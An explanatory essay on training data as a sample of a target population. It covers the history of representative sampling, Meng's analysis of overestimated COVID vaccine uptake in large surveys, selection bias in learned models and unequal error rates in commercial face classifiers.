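# What training data represents and what models can infer about unseen instances

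## What a training set is a sample of

A training set is a collection of examples from which a computer program, called a model, learns a task. To build a model that recognises chairs, engineers gather photographs, label each one "chair" or "not a chair", and run a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. Nobody writes down what a chair is. Language models learn from text in much the same way, with the next word in each document serving as the label.

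The examples in a training set are always fewer than the things they represent. A photographed kitchen chair is one instance of the concept "chair", which also includes chairs that have never been photographed and chairs that have not been built yet. Those other chairs are the ones that matter in use, since the engineers already have labels for the ones in the training set. In statistics, the target population is all the chairs someone wants to draw conclusions about, and the training set is a sample. Statisticians have argued since the 1890s about what makes a sample good.

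Engineers usually check a model by splitting their collection at random, training the model on one part, and counting its mistakes on the other, the held-out test set. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples, because it will do badly on the held-out ones, but it can't reveal a fault that both parts share. If all the photographs came from furniture catalogues, a low error on the held-out ones is weak evidence of how well the model will recognise chairs in dim living rooms with coats on them. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, point out that "generalisation" in machine learning often means only success on more data from the same source, and that people can easily take the word to mean success in the world outside.

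Engineers call it distribution shift when the mix of instances a system meets in use differs from the mix in its training data. The standard theory of learning from labelled examples assumes that there is no such shift. The statistician David Hand, whom Chasalow and Levy quote, thought this assumption "perhaps more often incorrect than correct". Shift can happen because somebody moves a system to a new country or because the world changes. Sometimes the system itself causes it, because people act on its predictions and so change the cases it meets next.

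### Rules, lists and examples

How much a set of examples can determine depends on the role they play. In *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong distinguishes three ways of defining a word. An intensional definition gives a rule, such as "bachelors are unmarried males". An extensional definition lists everything the word covers, such as all the countries of the European Union. An ostensive definition points to some examples and leaves the learner to extrapolate to other cases. Children learn "dog" this way, and most adults never replace what they learned with a better definition.

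A training set is an ostensive definition on a large scale, with the non-examples included. (A comment under the essay adds that pointing at a dog in the street already does some of this, since it implies that the lamp post next to it is something else.)

A complete list of instances would be safer than a sample, but for most concepts nobody can make one. A list of all human faces would be out of date within hours because people are constantly being born. Chairs pose a further problem because a model's input is a view of a chair, and a single chair gives a different photograph for every angle, lamp and cushion. The list of true statements is infinite, since 2 is greater than 1, 3 is greater than 1, and so on. Many concepts also have unclear boundaries. Two careful people listing the world's chairs would disagree about bean bags and about tree stumps at campsites, and more counting would not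 settle the disagreement. The same applies to whether masks and portraits count as faces, or whether "the soup is too salty" counts as a true statement.

Rules do not work much better. According to the old story, Plato defined a human as a featherless biped, Diogenes produced a plucked chicken, and Plato added "with broad flat nails". Armstrong is interested in how quickly Plato amended the definition, without considering whether the chicken might be human. Plato already had a concept of "human", learned from examples, and the rule was an attempt to describe it that happened to work for the creatures people met in Athens.

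Armstrong calls a rule of this kind a distinction, meaning that it only separates members from non-members among the things someone has met so far. Suppose a person has grown up where every dog is small and black, and where no other animal or object of that size is black. The test "is it small and black?" then picks out every dog and nothing else. If the person held back a few cases to check the test, the test would sort those correctly too, because they come from the same surroundings.

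Then the person travels. White poodles fail the test, and black rocks pass it.

Nothing in the original examples was false, and the test still works at home. A rule fits the evidence perfectly if it gives "yes" for every dog met so far and "no" for everything else met so far. The difficulty is logical, because that condition doesn't limit the rule's answers for things not yet met. A great many rules therefore satisfy it, including "small and black", "barks", and "small and black or else a poodle". Choosing among them requires something beyond the examples, such as prior knowledge about animals or a built-in preference for one sort of rule over another.

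Armstrong also asserts that neural networks, which underlie most current AI, typically learn distinctions and then extend them to dramatically wrong results. The essay illustrates this claim but does not test it. It also presumes that "dog" has one natural extension from the small black examples, while admitting that there could be several candidates. That presumption is awkward in one of the essay's own cases, where the traveller first reaches a place with wolves and Saint Bernards. The traveller might reasonably include the wolves, get used to the wider category, and extend it until it becomes "dogs and wolves". Another traveller might exclude the Saint Bernards and end with "small dogs". Someone who saw all the world's animals at once would more likely arrive at the usual category. So the result may depend on the order of the examples as well as on the examples themselves. One commenter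 found the general point plausible but the dog example unconvincing. Armstrong's proposed remedy relies on what the learner knows about other things, but the simplest help would have been to include a white poodle and a black rock among the early examples.

### From Kiaer's miniature to Neyman's method

People who want that sort of help usually ask for "representative" data. The term comes from government statistics. In 1895 Anders Kiaer, the first director of Norway's statistical office, told the International Statistical Institute in Bern that a state could learn about its people without counting all of them. Brewer's *The First Controversy* recounts that Kiaer thought a "partial investigation" would do if the part reflected the whole in miniature. Nearly everyone else believed that only a complete census gave useful information. One strong critic, von Mayr, replied, "no calculations when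 observations can be made" (quoted in Kalton, 2023, *Probability vs. Nonprobability Sampling*).

Kiaer presented two surveys. For one, on income and property, the office selected from the census returns about 11,400 men who were aged 17, 22, 27 and so on and whose names began with certain letters. For the other, on living conditions, it used the census to work out how many people each rural county should supply, about 80,000 across the country, and told its enumerators to visit the well-to-do and the poor as well as the middling. Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, finds two ideas of a good sample in Kiaer's work. One is a sample chosen by a procedure that leaves no room for anybody's preferences, and the other is a sample whose make-up matches the population's. A sample can meet the first standard without meeting the second, because an impartial draw can still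 select too many people from one group and too few from another.

Kiaer argued that a miniature of a population can be trusted even on matters that no census has covered, comparing the two to a small and a large barrel of mixed contents. If probes in every direction find the same mixture in both barrels, then one may examine the small barrel further and draw conclusions about the large one. Chasalow and Levy describe the hope behind this as universal representativeness, a match on every variable, including those that nobody has looked at.

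Kiaer's own figures gave some reason for doubt. In the towns, the second sample agreed closely with the census on occupation, but 60% of its men were married, against 53% in the census. Kiaer suspected that enumerators had trouble finding young single men at home. Another explanation was that the staff had set aside mostly unmarried men while correcting the sample's occupations to match the census. If so, the correction made the sample less representative on marital status. According to Kalton, Kiaer eventually admitted that he had seriously underestimated the extent of disability in Norway, a figure on which an expensive insurance law depended, and large-scale representative surveys disappeared there.

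The idea survived elsewhere, and by 1926 the Institute accepted sampling. Its commission endorsed two methods: random selection and purposive selection, in which the investigator picks groups so that the sample's averages match known averages of the population. Chasalow and Levy repeat a textbook example, in which the average length of people's right arms is estimated by measuring the right arms of people whose left arms are of average length. This works very well because the lengths of a person's two arms are closely related, but few of the things governments want to know are so closely related to something already known.

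The Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani used purposive selection to keep a sample of the 1921 census returns before the originals were destroyed. They chose 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the averages of seven characteristics matched the national ones. Neyman (1934) reports in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* that when they compared the sample with the country, the seven averages matched but those of other characteristics often did not. The spread of values matched even less well, including for the seven chosen characteristics. Gini and Galvani came to doubt that "a generally representative sample" had any precise meaning.

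Jerzy Neyman, a Polish statistician, thought that it might, but proposed to define something else: a representative *method*. Let *X* be the unknown quantity, say the average income in a country. From any sample Σ that the method could produce, the statistician calculates a lower limit X₁(Σ) and an upper limit X₂(Σ), and then states that

X₁(Σ) ≤ *X* ≤ X₂(Σ).

The method is representative if such statements are wrong no more often than a rate fixed in advance, for instance one time in a hundred, whatever the population is like. Random selection can meet this standard, including stratified random selection, which divides the population into groups and draws at random within each. Purposive selection cannot, because its accuracy depends on assumptions that only a much larger enquiry could check. Neyman allowed that it may give perfect results, but he attributed any such success to intuition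 and luck.

By this definition, no single sample is representative or unrepresentative, and Neyman accepted that consequence. On his advice, a Polish institute studying the country's workers had divided Poland into 113 groups and drawn 1,621 of its 123,383 small districts. The census figures that could have confirmed the result had not been published when Neyman wrote. He argued that the advice would have been sound even if the draw had turned out badly, because he could calculate beforehand that certain errors had at most a one in a hundred chance of exceeding 5%.

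Zhao objects that statisticians do not in practice treat a sample's make-up as irrelevant. The US National Comorbidity Survey, a psychiatric survey that came about as close to random selection as a study of its size can, ended up with 47.5% men where the population had 49.1%, and its staff gave the men's answers extra weight. Zhao would call a sample representative if it is balanced on all the relevant features, however it was drawn. This definition appeals to researchers who have to work with the data they can get, but it depends heavily on which features count as relevant, as Gini and Galvani discovered with their seven characteristics. The older reply, which Chasalow and Levy quote from the statistician Margaret Hogg, is that only a random sample lets researchers argue from the features they have checked to those they cannot check.

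The quarrel has limited practical importance for training data, which seldom meets Neyman's conditions. Kalton lists them: a sampling frame (the list or source from which to draw) that covers the whole target population, a known and non-zero chance of selection for every member, a response from everyone selected, and weights to correct for unequal chances. Polish districts can be found on a list, but for the reasons above there is no such list of chairs, and an engineer who collects photographs from the web cannot state what chance any given chair had of being included. The formal guarantees of random selection are therefore mostly unavailable, and people who call a training set representative must mean something else.

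### Reflection and coverage

What else they might mean is the subject of a series of papers that the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller began in 1979. They collected uses of "representative sample" and sorted them. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, summarise the six meanings:

- praise for the data, with no argument behind it
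- the absence of selective forces, so that nothing in the collecting favoured some members over others
- a miniature of the population, with the same proportions
- a typical or ideal case
- coverage of the population's variety, with something from every relevant part
- a placeholder for a sampling method that the writer goes on to describe

The fourth tends to leave people out. In 1929 Robert and Helen Lynd published *Middletown*, a study of Muncie, Indiana, which they had picked to be "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". They wrote that its Black and foreign-born population was unusually small for an industrial city, and that they considered this an advantage. Chasalow and Levy reproduce a table from the book showing schoolchildren's opinions on whether the white race is the best on earth. The table excludes Black pupils' answers, according to a note beneath it.

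Kruskal and Mosteller favoured the sixth meaning, under which writers who must use the word "representative" should say exactly how they drew the sample. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also want something measurable. They keep three concepts. Reflection means that the sample matches the proportions of the target population, and coverage means that it contains enough of every relevant kind, whatever the proportions. The third, a single example that stands for a group, matters less for a large training set. A random sample may provide reflection or coverage, depending on how it is drawn.

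Suppose that 90% of the chairs in a country's homes are ordinary four-legged ones, 9% are swivel chairs and 1% are rocking chairs, and that an engineer can afford 300 photographs.

| Kind of chair | Share in homes | Photographs for reflection | Photographs for coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | 90% | 270 | 100 |
| Swivel | 9% | 27 | 100 |
| Rocking | 1% | 3 | 100 |

Anyone who wants to know how common rocking chairs are should take the first set, since the second would suggest that every third chair rocks. Anyone who wants a model to recognise rocking chairs should take the second, because three photographs show very little of how they vary. (Coverage does not strictly require equal numbers, only enough of each kind. Equal shares are the simplest way to get there.)

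For coverage, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest measures including the Shannon entropy, −Σ *s* log *s*, where *s* is the share of each kind in the sample. Entropy is zero when there is only one kind and highest when all shares are equal. With natural logarithms, the first set scores 0.36 and the second 1.10, the maximum for three kinds. Reflection can be measured by the distance between the sample's distribution and the population's, for example the least work needed to reshape one into the other if both were heaps of earth. For the first set this distance is zero, a perfect match.

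The choice of proportions affects the test set as much as the training set. A model might make mistakes on 2% of four-legged chairs, 5% of swivel chairs and 40% of rocking chairs. Its error rate would be 2.65% on a test set with the proportions found in real homes, and 15.7% on one with equal numbers of each type. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the first will not guess how badly the model does on rocking chairs.

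If the engineer knows the true shares, though, weights can make the second set reflect the homes, by counting each four-legged chair 2.7 times, each swivel chair 0.27 times and each rocking chair 0.03 times. Weights can't turn the first set into the second, because they can't make three rocking chairs into a hundred different ones. But the true shares are often unknown. Using a set like the second can also lower average accuracy, as Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found in an experiment with US Census records.

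Complaints about data are ambiguous in the same way. Chasalow and Levy observe that "representation bias" may mean that a group's share of the data is wrong, or that its share is right but the group is too small for the model to learn about. Fixing the second problem requires deliberately giving the group more than its correct share.

### Why no sample matches on everything

The chairs above differ in only one respect, which makes the arithmetic easy. Real photographs of chairs also differ in colour, material, room, lighting and angle. Twenty yes-or-no features give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, so a set of a million photographs averages less than one per combination. Matching the frequency of each feature separately doesn't help either. If half of all chairs are wooden and half are red, a sample can match both proportions even if every red chair in it is wooden, and then the model has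 no red plastic chairs to learn from.

Matching on several attributes quickly divides the data into many small groups. In their Census experiment, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard matched only age, sex and race to keep the groups from becoming too small, but three age bands, two sexes and nine racial categories still produced 54 groups. They also cite an attempt to balance the people shown in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which could balance only one attribute at a time.

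Chasalow and Levy add two objections that more data would not remove. Nobody can check every possible variable, because there is no complete list of variables. And if a population contained a perfect miniature of itself, that miniature should contain its own miniature, and so on until the miniatures were too small to represent anything. They borrow an illustration from Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Congress", in which a group of idealists tries to assemble delegates for all of humanity. One member, a rancher, could represent cattlemen, but also Uruguayans, men with red beards and people sitting in armchairs, and in the end the only adequate congress is the whole world.

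Someone has to choose which variables to consider, usually before knowing which ones will matter. Someone who has seen only small black dogs, for example, has no reason to think of colour as a variable.

Every training set is a sample of the past, because no one can collect records from the future. Chasalow and Levy describe a dispute of the 1880s, in which American life insurers charged Black customers the full price for two thirds of the usual benefit. The insurers cited the 1870 census and other data, which showed higher death rates among Black Americans, and claimed that the difference was permanent. Their opponents argued that the end of slavery had broken the link between those figures and the future, an objection that applied even if the figures had been accurate when collected. They also argued that equal treatment was a right, whatever the figures were. From 1884 they won anti-discrimination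 laws in a number of northern states. Their first argument is about distribution shift, while the second is a claim about rights that better sampling would not have answered.

### What dataset builders claimed

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also examined what dataset makers meant by "representative". They read the 108 papers that introduced new datasets in the 2021 datasets track of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and recorded every sense of the word that each paper relied on, so a paper could count more than once. Of these, 66 (61%) relied on coverage and only 15 (14%) on the idea of a miniature of the population. Another 41 discussed selective forces, mostly to concede that their data were not representative, and 10 simply asserted that their data were. One of those ten called its questions "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information". At ICCV 2021, a computer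 vision conference, 27 of the 32 dataset papers relied on coverage and 10 on a miniature.

These counts cover what authors wrote and do not establish that any of the datasets had the coverage described. Authors may prefer to claim coverage partly because NeurIPS recommended a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, and its question about representativeness gives geographic coverage as the example. A more basic reason to expect this preference is that coverage is easier to claim. A builder who claims a miniature of the population has to know the population's proportions, which hardly anyone knows for chairs or web pages, while a claim of coverage needs only a list of the relevant kinds, which the builder can draw up from those that come to mind. Some authors did acknowledge gaps in their data. One paper, on a collection about European church buildings, reported that two thirds of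 the data came from Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Spain, most likely because Wikipedia's volunteers were most active there.

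## Vaccination surveys in which size did not make up for selection

Claims like these are hard to check without a complete count. But in the spring of 2021, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency of the United States, had a nearly complete count of the country's adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Surveys also estimated this number at the time.

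The largest of the surveys, Delphi-Facebook, invited a random sample of Facebook's active users every day and collected about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000 every two weeks. The news company Axios and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed only about 1,000 people at a time, from an online panel that Ipsos recruited by sampling home addresses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared all three with the CDC's figures. By May, Delphi-Facebook's estimate of first-dose uptake was 17 percentage points too high and Household Pulse's was 14 points too high, while the Axios-Ipsos estimate was off by 4.2 points.

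The CDC's count was also imperfect. With a 5% allowance for error in that count, the Delphi-Facebook survey was off by between 14 and 20 points. Bradley's team answered critics in *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, and added that the CDC had reportedly counted too many first doses. If so, the surveys were even further off than the team had calculated.

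### Where the 17 points came from

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng, a member of the team, had already worked out how a sample's size trades off against the way people get into it. An agency had asked whether to trust a 5% survey sample or administrative records covering 80% of a population. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) addresses this question with an identity that takes only a few lines to derive.

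Number the adults in the country from 1 to *N*. Let *Y* be 1 for an adult who has had a dose and 0 for one who has not, and let *R* be 1 for an adult whose answer the survey records and 0 for everyone else. The survey has *n* responses, a share *f* = *n*/*N* of the population. If "avg" means the average over all *N* adults, the true uptake is avg(*Y*). The survey's estimate is avg(*RY*)/avg(*R*), because only respondents count. Subtracting one from the other gives

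error = [avg(*RY*) − avg(*R*) × avg(*Y*)] / avg(*R*).

The top line is the covariance of *R* and *Y*. It is zero if vaccinated and unvaccinated adults respond at the same rate, and positive if vaccinated adults respond more. Any covariance equals a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Here avg(*R*) is *f*, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1−*f*)), so the expression simplifies to

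error = ρ × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × σ.

Meng calls ρ, the correlation between responding and being vaccinated, the data defect correlation. The middle term depends on how much of the population is missing from the sample. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of *Y*, which is at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any sample, regardless of how it was collected, as long as the answers are true.

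The United States has about 255 million adults. With 250,000 responses, (*N* − *n*)/*n* is 1,019 and its square root is about 32. Multiplying that by σ = 0.5 gives 16, so a correlation of 0.0107 is enough to produce an error of 17 percentage points.

That tiny correlation reflects a large difference in behaviour. Suppose that half of all adults are vaccinated and the survey finds 67%. Then 167,500 of its responses came from vaccinated adults and 82,500 from an equally large group of unvaccinated adults, so the vaccinated were about twice as likely to respond. The correlation is tiny because almost nobody in either group responded, about 13 in 10,000 of the vaccinated and 6 in 10,000 of the unvaccinated.

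*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that random selection keeps the correlation on the order of 1/√*N*, which is about 0.00006 for American adults. The correlation behind the 17 points is 170 times as large.

Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally accurate estimate on average. A simple random sample of *m* adults has a typical squared error of σ²/*m*. Setting this equal to 0.17² gives *m* = 0.25/0.0289, or 8.65, so by this measure a quarter of a million responses were equivalent to fewer than ten random ones. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) makes the same calculation for the Axios-Ipsos panel between February and May 2021. Its thousand or so responses were equivalent to a median of 859 random ones,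 and 138 at worst.

The population's size matters too. Dividing the survey's error by the typical error of a random sample of the same size gives approximately ρ√*N*, so the same correlation does relatively more harm in a bigger population. Meng first applied this to the 2016 presidential election, where a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump would have made 2.3 million responses worth about 400. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the exercise for 2024 with a survey of 60,000 people, chosen to match American adults on traits such as gender and race. It still under-represented Trump voters. The 4,222 respondents in Texas were worth 19 random ones for estimating Trump's share, and the 88 in Wyoming were worth 17. (These figures include respondents who did not vote, but the errors were almost as large among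 those whose votes Chooi could confirm.)

### More responses and a narrower interval

Surveys usually publish each estimate with a 95% interval, calculated as if chance were the only source of error. The interval's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of respondents. We can vary only *n* in the example above, in which true uptake is 50% and vaccinated adults are about twice as likely to respond as unvaccinated adults.

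| Responses | Typical estimate | Stated 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 67% | 49% to 85% |
| 100 | 67% | 58% to 76% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 64% to 70% |
| 250,000 | 67% | 66.8% to 67.2% |

Only the smallest survey's interval includes the true value, and it does so because it is wide. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

Gelman agreed that quality matters more than quantity but didn't see a paradox. Bradley's team had written that larger samples magnify the effect of bias, and Gelman pointed out that a smaller Delphi-Facebook survey would have been just as biased. The team accepted this but replied that bias accounts for a larger share of the total error as the sample grows, because the error due to chance shrinks. Meng added that the paradox is the mistake of treating an interval that covers only chance error as if it covered all error.

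If ρ stayed at 0.0107 as the survey grew, reducing the error to one point would take about 56 million responses, or 22% of all adults, while a random sample of 2,500 would typically be as accurate. Even that estimate is optimistic, because ρ would not stay constant. If a survey invites more people and they respond at the same rates as those already invited, ρ rises roughly in proportion to √*n* and the error remains at 17 points.

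### What reweighting can repair

All three surveys weighted their responses. Yang and colleagues report that women made up 67% of Delphi-Facebook's American respondents, and that weighting reduced this to 52%, close to the true 51%. But the survey did not weight by education. College-educated people were 80% of respondents before weighting and 79% after, compared with 61% of American adults.

The obvious remedy is to add education to the weights. Whether this works depends on why people respond. For example, suppose there are equal numbers of graduates and non-graduates, and 60% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates are vaccinated, so the true vaccination rate is 50%.

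Suppose first that graduates are twice as likely to respond, whether or not they are vaccinated. The raw estimate is 53.3%, and weighting the two groups equally brings it to exactly 50%. Now suppose that education does not affect response, but that people who trust official health advice respond more and get vaccinated more, so that within each group vaccinated people are twice as likely to respond. Measured uptake is then 75% among graduates and 57% among non-graduates. The raw estimate is 66.7%, and weighting by education lowers it only to 66.1%. Researchers can weight by trust in health advice only if the survey recorded it and they know how common it is in the population.

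Adjusting for recorded traits alone can remove the bias only if the answers are what statisticians call "missing at random". This means that among people with the same recorded traits, the chance of responding does not depend on the unrecorded answer. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) uses the term "non-ignorable" for a mechanism in which it does.

The vaccination surveys look more like the second case. Household Pulse did weight by education and race, as Bradley and colleagues noted, but its estimate of vaccine uptake was still 14 points too high. A telephone survey in India by the polling organisation CVoter, which Yang and colleagues examined, is an even clearer example. After weighting, it matched the census almost exactly on age, gender, education and rural share, yet it overestimated uptake by 14 points on average. The estimate from the Indian edition of the Facebook survey, whose weighted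 sample was still 66% male, was 37 points too high.

*Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (von Glasenapp, 2025) compared dozens of German surveys with official vaccination records. For adults under 60, weighting reduced the error in 18 of the 23 surveys that supplied weights, but the average error fell only from 11 percentage points to 9. Early in the campaign, most surveys underestimated the vaccination rate, possibly because they missed care-home residents and others who were vaccinated first. Later, most overestimated it.

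Such reversals are a problem for another kind of correction, which uses the correlation from an earlier occasion when the true figure became known. Chooi used the average correlation for Trump voters in 2016 to correct the 2024 survey, which cut the typical error in his estimates of state vote shares from 13 points to 5. Chooi acknowledges that this worked because the two elections had similar correlations. In Germany, correcting the summer's surveys with the spring's bias would often have made them worse.

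### A survey built to track change

Reinhart and Tibshirani, who ran Delphi-Facebook, argued in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that Bradley's team had judged the survey by the wrong task. They accepted that it overestimated vaccination, but they had designed it to detect sudden rises in COVID symptoms in particular cities and counties within days, which is why it needed so many responses. A constant bias does not affect this task, because it cancels out when one day's figure is subtracted from the next.

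They also tested how well the survey ranked the states by vaccine uptake, using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if every pair of states is in the right order and 0 if as many pairs are wrong as right. On 27 March, the date that Bradley's team had used in an early draft, Delphi-Facebook scored only 0.26. But most adults were not yet eligible for vaccination and the states had similar rates, so even a random sample would have had trouble ranking them. Reinhart and Tibshirani's simulations indicated that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to match the survey. By early May the score was about 0.8, which means that roughly nine pairs in ten were in the right order, and a sample worth only ten people could not have ranked the fifty states that well.

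This defence is consistent with Meng's point that data can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another. Yang and colleagues calculated that the American survey was worth a median of 15 random respondents for estimating the level of uptake, but about 10,000 for the change from one week to the next and about 2,000 for the gap between men and women.

The biases did not cancel completely, though. Reinhart and Tibshirani describe a model in which half the population is only half as likely to get vaccinated and a quarter as likely to respond. If these ratios stay fixed, the survey's estimate is always 1.2 times true uptake, so it is 18% when true uptake is 15%, and 72% when true uptake is 60%. The error could therefore grow without the survey getting any worse, but the survey would also exaggerate every increase by a fifth. The median error in Yang and colleagues' weekly changes was only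 0.7 points, but thirteen such errors in the same direction add up to about nine points.

Later in the year, the surveys' trend also became inaccurate. Bradley's team extended the comparison to December and found that both large surveys' estimates of uptake had levelled off in late July while the CDC's count kept rising. By late November the CDC's figure had caught up with theirs. Meng warned against reading this as an improvement, since any two lines that are not parallel will cross somewhere.

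Reinhart and Tibshirani also objected that the identity attributes the whole error to who responded, when some unvaccinated people may have claimed to be vaccinated. Delphi-Facebook and Household Pulse asked respondents directly whether they had had a vaccine. Axios-Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers, so an unvaccinated person who knew someone vaccinated could still truthfully say yes. Nobody had tried the different wordings on the same people, so it is unknown how much of the 17 points came from false answers.

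### From one average to a learned rule

Photographs and text from the web resemble the Facebook survey more than the address-based panel. People choose what to upload, so the chance that a given chair or sentence ends up in a dataset may depend on the features a model needs to learn. *Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (2019) makes the general point that such problems of representativeness do not disappear as a training set grows.

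However, the surveys' arithmetic does not apply directly to models, because a survey estimates one number while a model learns a mapping, a rule for getting from an input to an answer. Meng calls individual prediction the harder problem and left it for a separate paper. In some respects, though, prediction is less sensitive to who responds. In the first version of the education example, graduates respond more whatever their vaccination status. The survey's average is therefore wrong, but a model that predicts vaccination from education learns the correct 60% and 40% without any weighting, because the extra graduates do not change the vaccination rate among graduates in the data.

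Weights can still help if the model is too simple to fit the groups separately and therefore fits the larger one best. *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) weights each example by the overall chance of selection divided by the chance of selection for examples with the same features. The method assumes that, among examples with the same features, selection does not depend on the label.

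In the second version, where trust in health advice affects both responding and vaccination, the mapping is wrong as well. The model learns 75% and 57%, and more responses only bring its estimates closer to those figures. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) studies the same problem in records of past decisions. For instance, a lender sees whether applicants repay only if it approved them. If loan officers relied on impressions they never wrote down, a model's error on the approved applicants can differ from its error on all applicants, even with unlimited data.

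Some kinds of instance may be missing from the training set. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that learns chairs and bikes from photographs and then has to recognise them in paintings. Reweighting the training set will not help, because it contains no paintings to count more heavily.

Meng's identity does apply exactly to a finished model's error rate, because an error rate is an average. Let *Y* be 1 for each image the model gets wrong and 0 for each one it gets right. Suppose the model fails on 20% of the views of chairs it is given in use, and people are half as likely to upload those views as the others. A held-out test set from the web will then show an error rate of about 11%, and a test set ten times as large will show the same rate with a narrower interval. Calculating ρ would require the true error rate. The CDC supplied the true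 vaccination rate, but no comparable source exists for chairs. Some researchers therefore try to bound the effect of selection instead of measuring it. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) proposes such a bound for medical models applied to their target population, and tests it on simulated data and real clinical records.

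## Face datasets and unequal error rates

Faces have an advantage over chairs for this kind of research because governments hold millions of face photographs labelled with a name, age and birthplace. Researchers can therefore count a system's mistakes separately for each group of people.

The builders of early face datasets used the faces that were easiest to find and name. Labeled Faces in the Wild, long the standard test of face recognition, came from Yahoo! news stories whose captions identified the people in the pictures. Later builders often chose celebrities because the web has many photographs of each one. MS-Celeb-1M, for example, contains ten million images of about 100,000 public figures. Commercial developers rarely describe their training sets. In *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the Federation of American Scientists expects them to be similar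 collections from the web or, at Google and Meta, photographs that users uploaded and labelled.

Face datasets built from news photographs mostly include people who appear in the news, and those people differ from the general population. Labeled Faces in the Wild was an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% white. Software can add to the skew, because builders often used a face detector to search large numbers of photographs, and any face the detector missed could not enter the dataset.

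In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) classified the people in two other collections by skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology. IJB-A, which the US government released in 2015 as a geographically diverse benchmark, was 79.6% lighter-skinned, and only 22 of its 500 public figures were darker-skinned women. Adience was 86.2% lighter-skinned.

If a test set has the same skew, its average error rate hides the consequences, as it did with the rocking chairs. Suppose 95% of the faces come from one group, and a system errs on 1% of them, while the other 5% come from a second group, and it errs on 20% of those. The overall error rate is only 1.95%, although the smaller group accounts for more than half of the mistakes. An engineer could lower the overall rate to 1% either by eliminating every mistake on the larger group or by cutting the smaller group's error rate from 20%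 to 1%.

### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a test set with better coverage. It contains the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked these countries because women hold a large share of the seats and because skin colour differs so much between the African and the Nordic ones. In the spring of 2017 they ran the portraits through three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female. These are the shares that each program got wrong:

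| Group | Share of test set | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The pattern was visible only when sex and skin type were considered together. Face++, a program from a Chinese company, did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, but misclassified a third of darker-skinned women. With the same error rate for each group, Microsoft's program would have had an overall error rate of 2.2% instead of 6.3% on a test set with IJB-A's proportions of those groups.

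The portraits from the Nordic parliaments were generally sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. So Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa's parliament, whose portraits were consistent in pose and lighting. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one else. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, however, so the true error rate for that group could be as high as 10% even though the program made no errors on them. Buolamwini and Gebru did not know what data the companies had trained on. They cautioned that skin colour itself might not be the cause, since it may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting as a woman that the training data lacked.

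After Microsoft rebalanced its data, its system soon made far fewer mistakes on Black women, according to the Federation of American Scientists. IBM challenged the result for its own system and said that its replication suggested an error rate of 3.5%. *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns*, a defence of the technology by the Security Industry Association, a trade group, includes IBM's reply.

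### Guessing a person's sex and recognising a person

The association objects that *Gender Shades* did not test face recognition. The three programs it tested classified the person in a photograph as a man or a woman, whereas face recognition determines whether two photographs show the same person. People still often cite the paper as proof that face recognition misidentifies dark-skinned women a third of the time.

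Sex classification and face recognition are different tasks, and the US government's own testers have complained that the two get confused. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public evaluation of face recognition algorithms, which companies enter voluntarily. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain that a sex classifier has its two possible answers built in and needs only one photograph. A recognition algorithm has no built-in representation of any particular person. It turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to compute a similarity score. During training, engineers adjust the algorithm so that the score rises when two photographs show the same person and falls when they show different people. In use, it mostly compares photographs of people who were not in the training set,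 and it reports a match if the score reaches a threshold.

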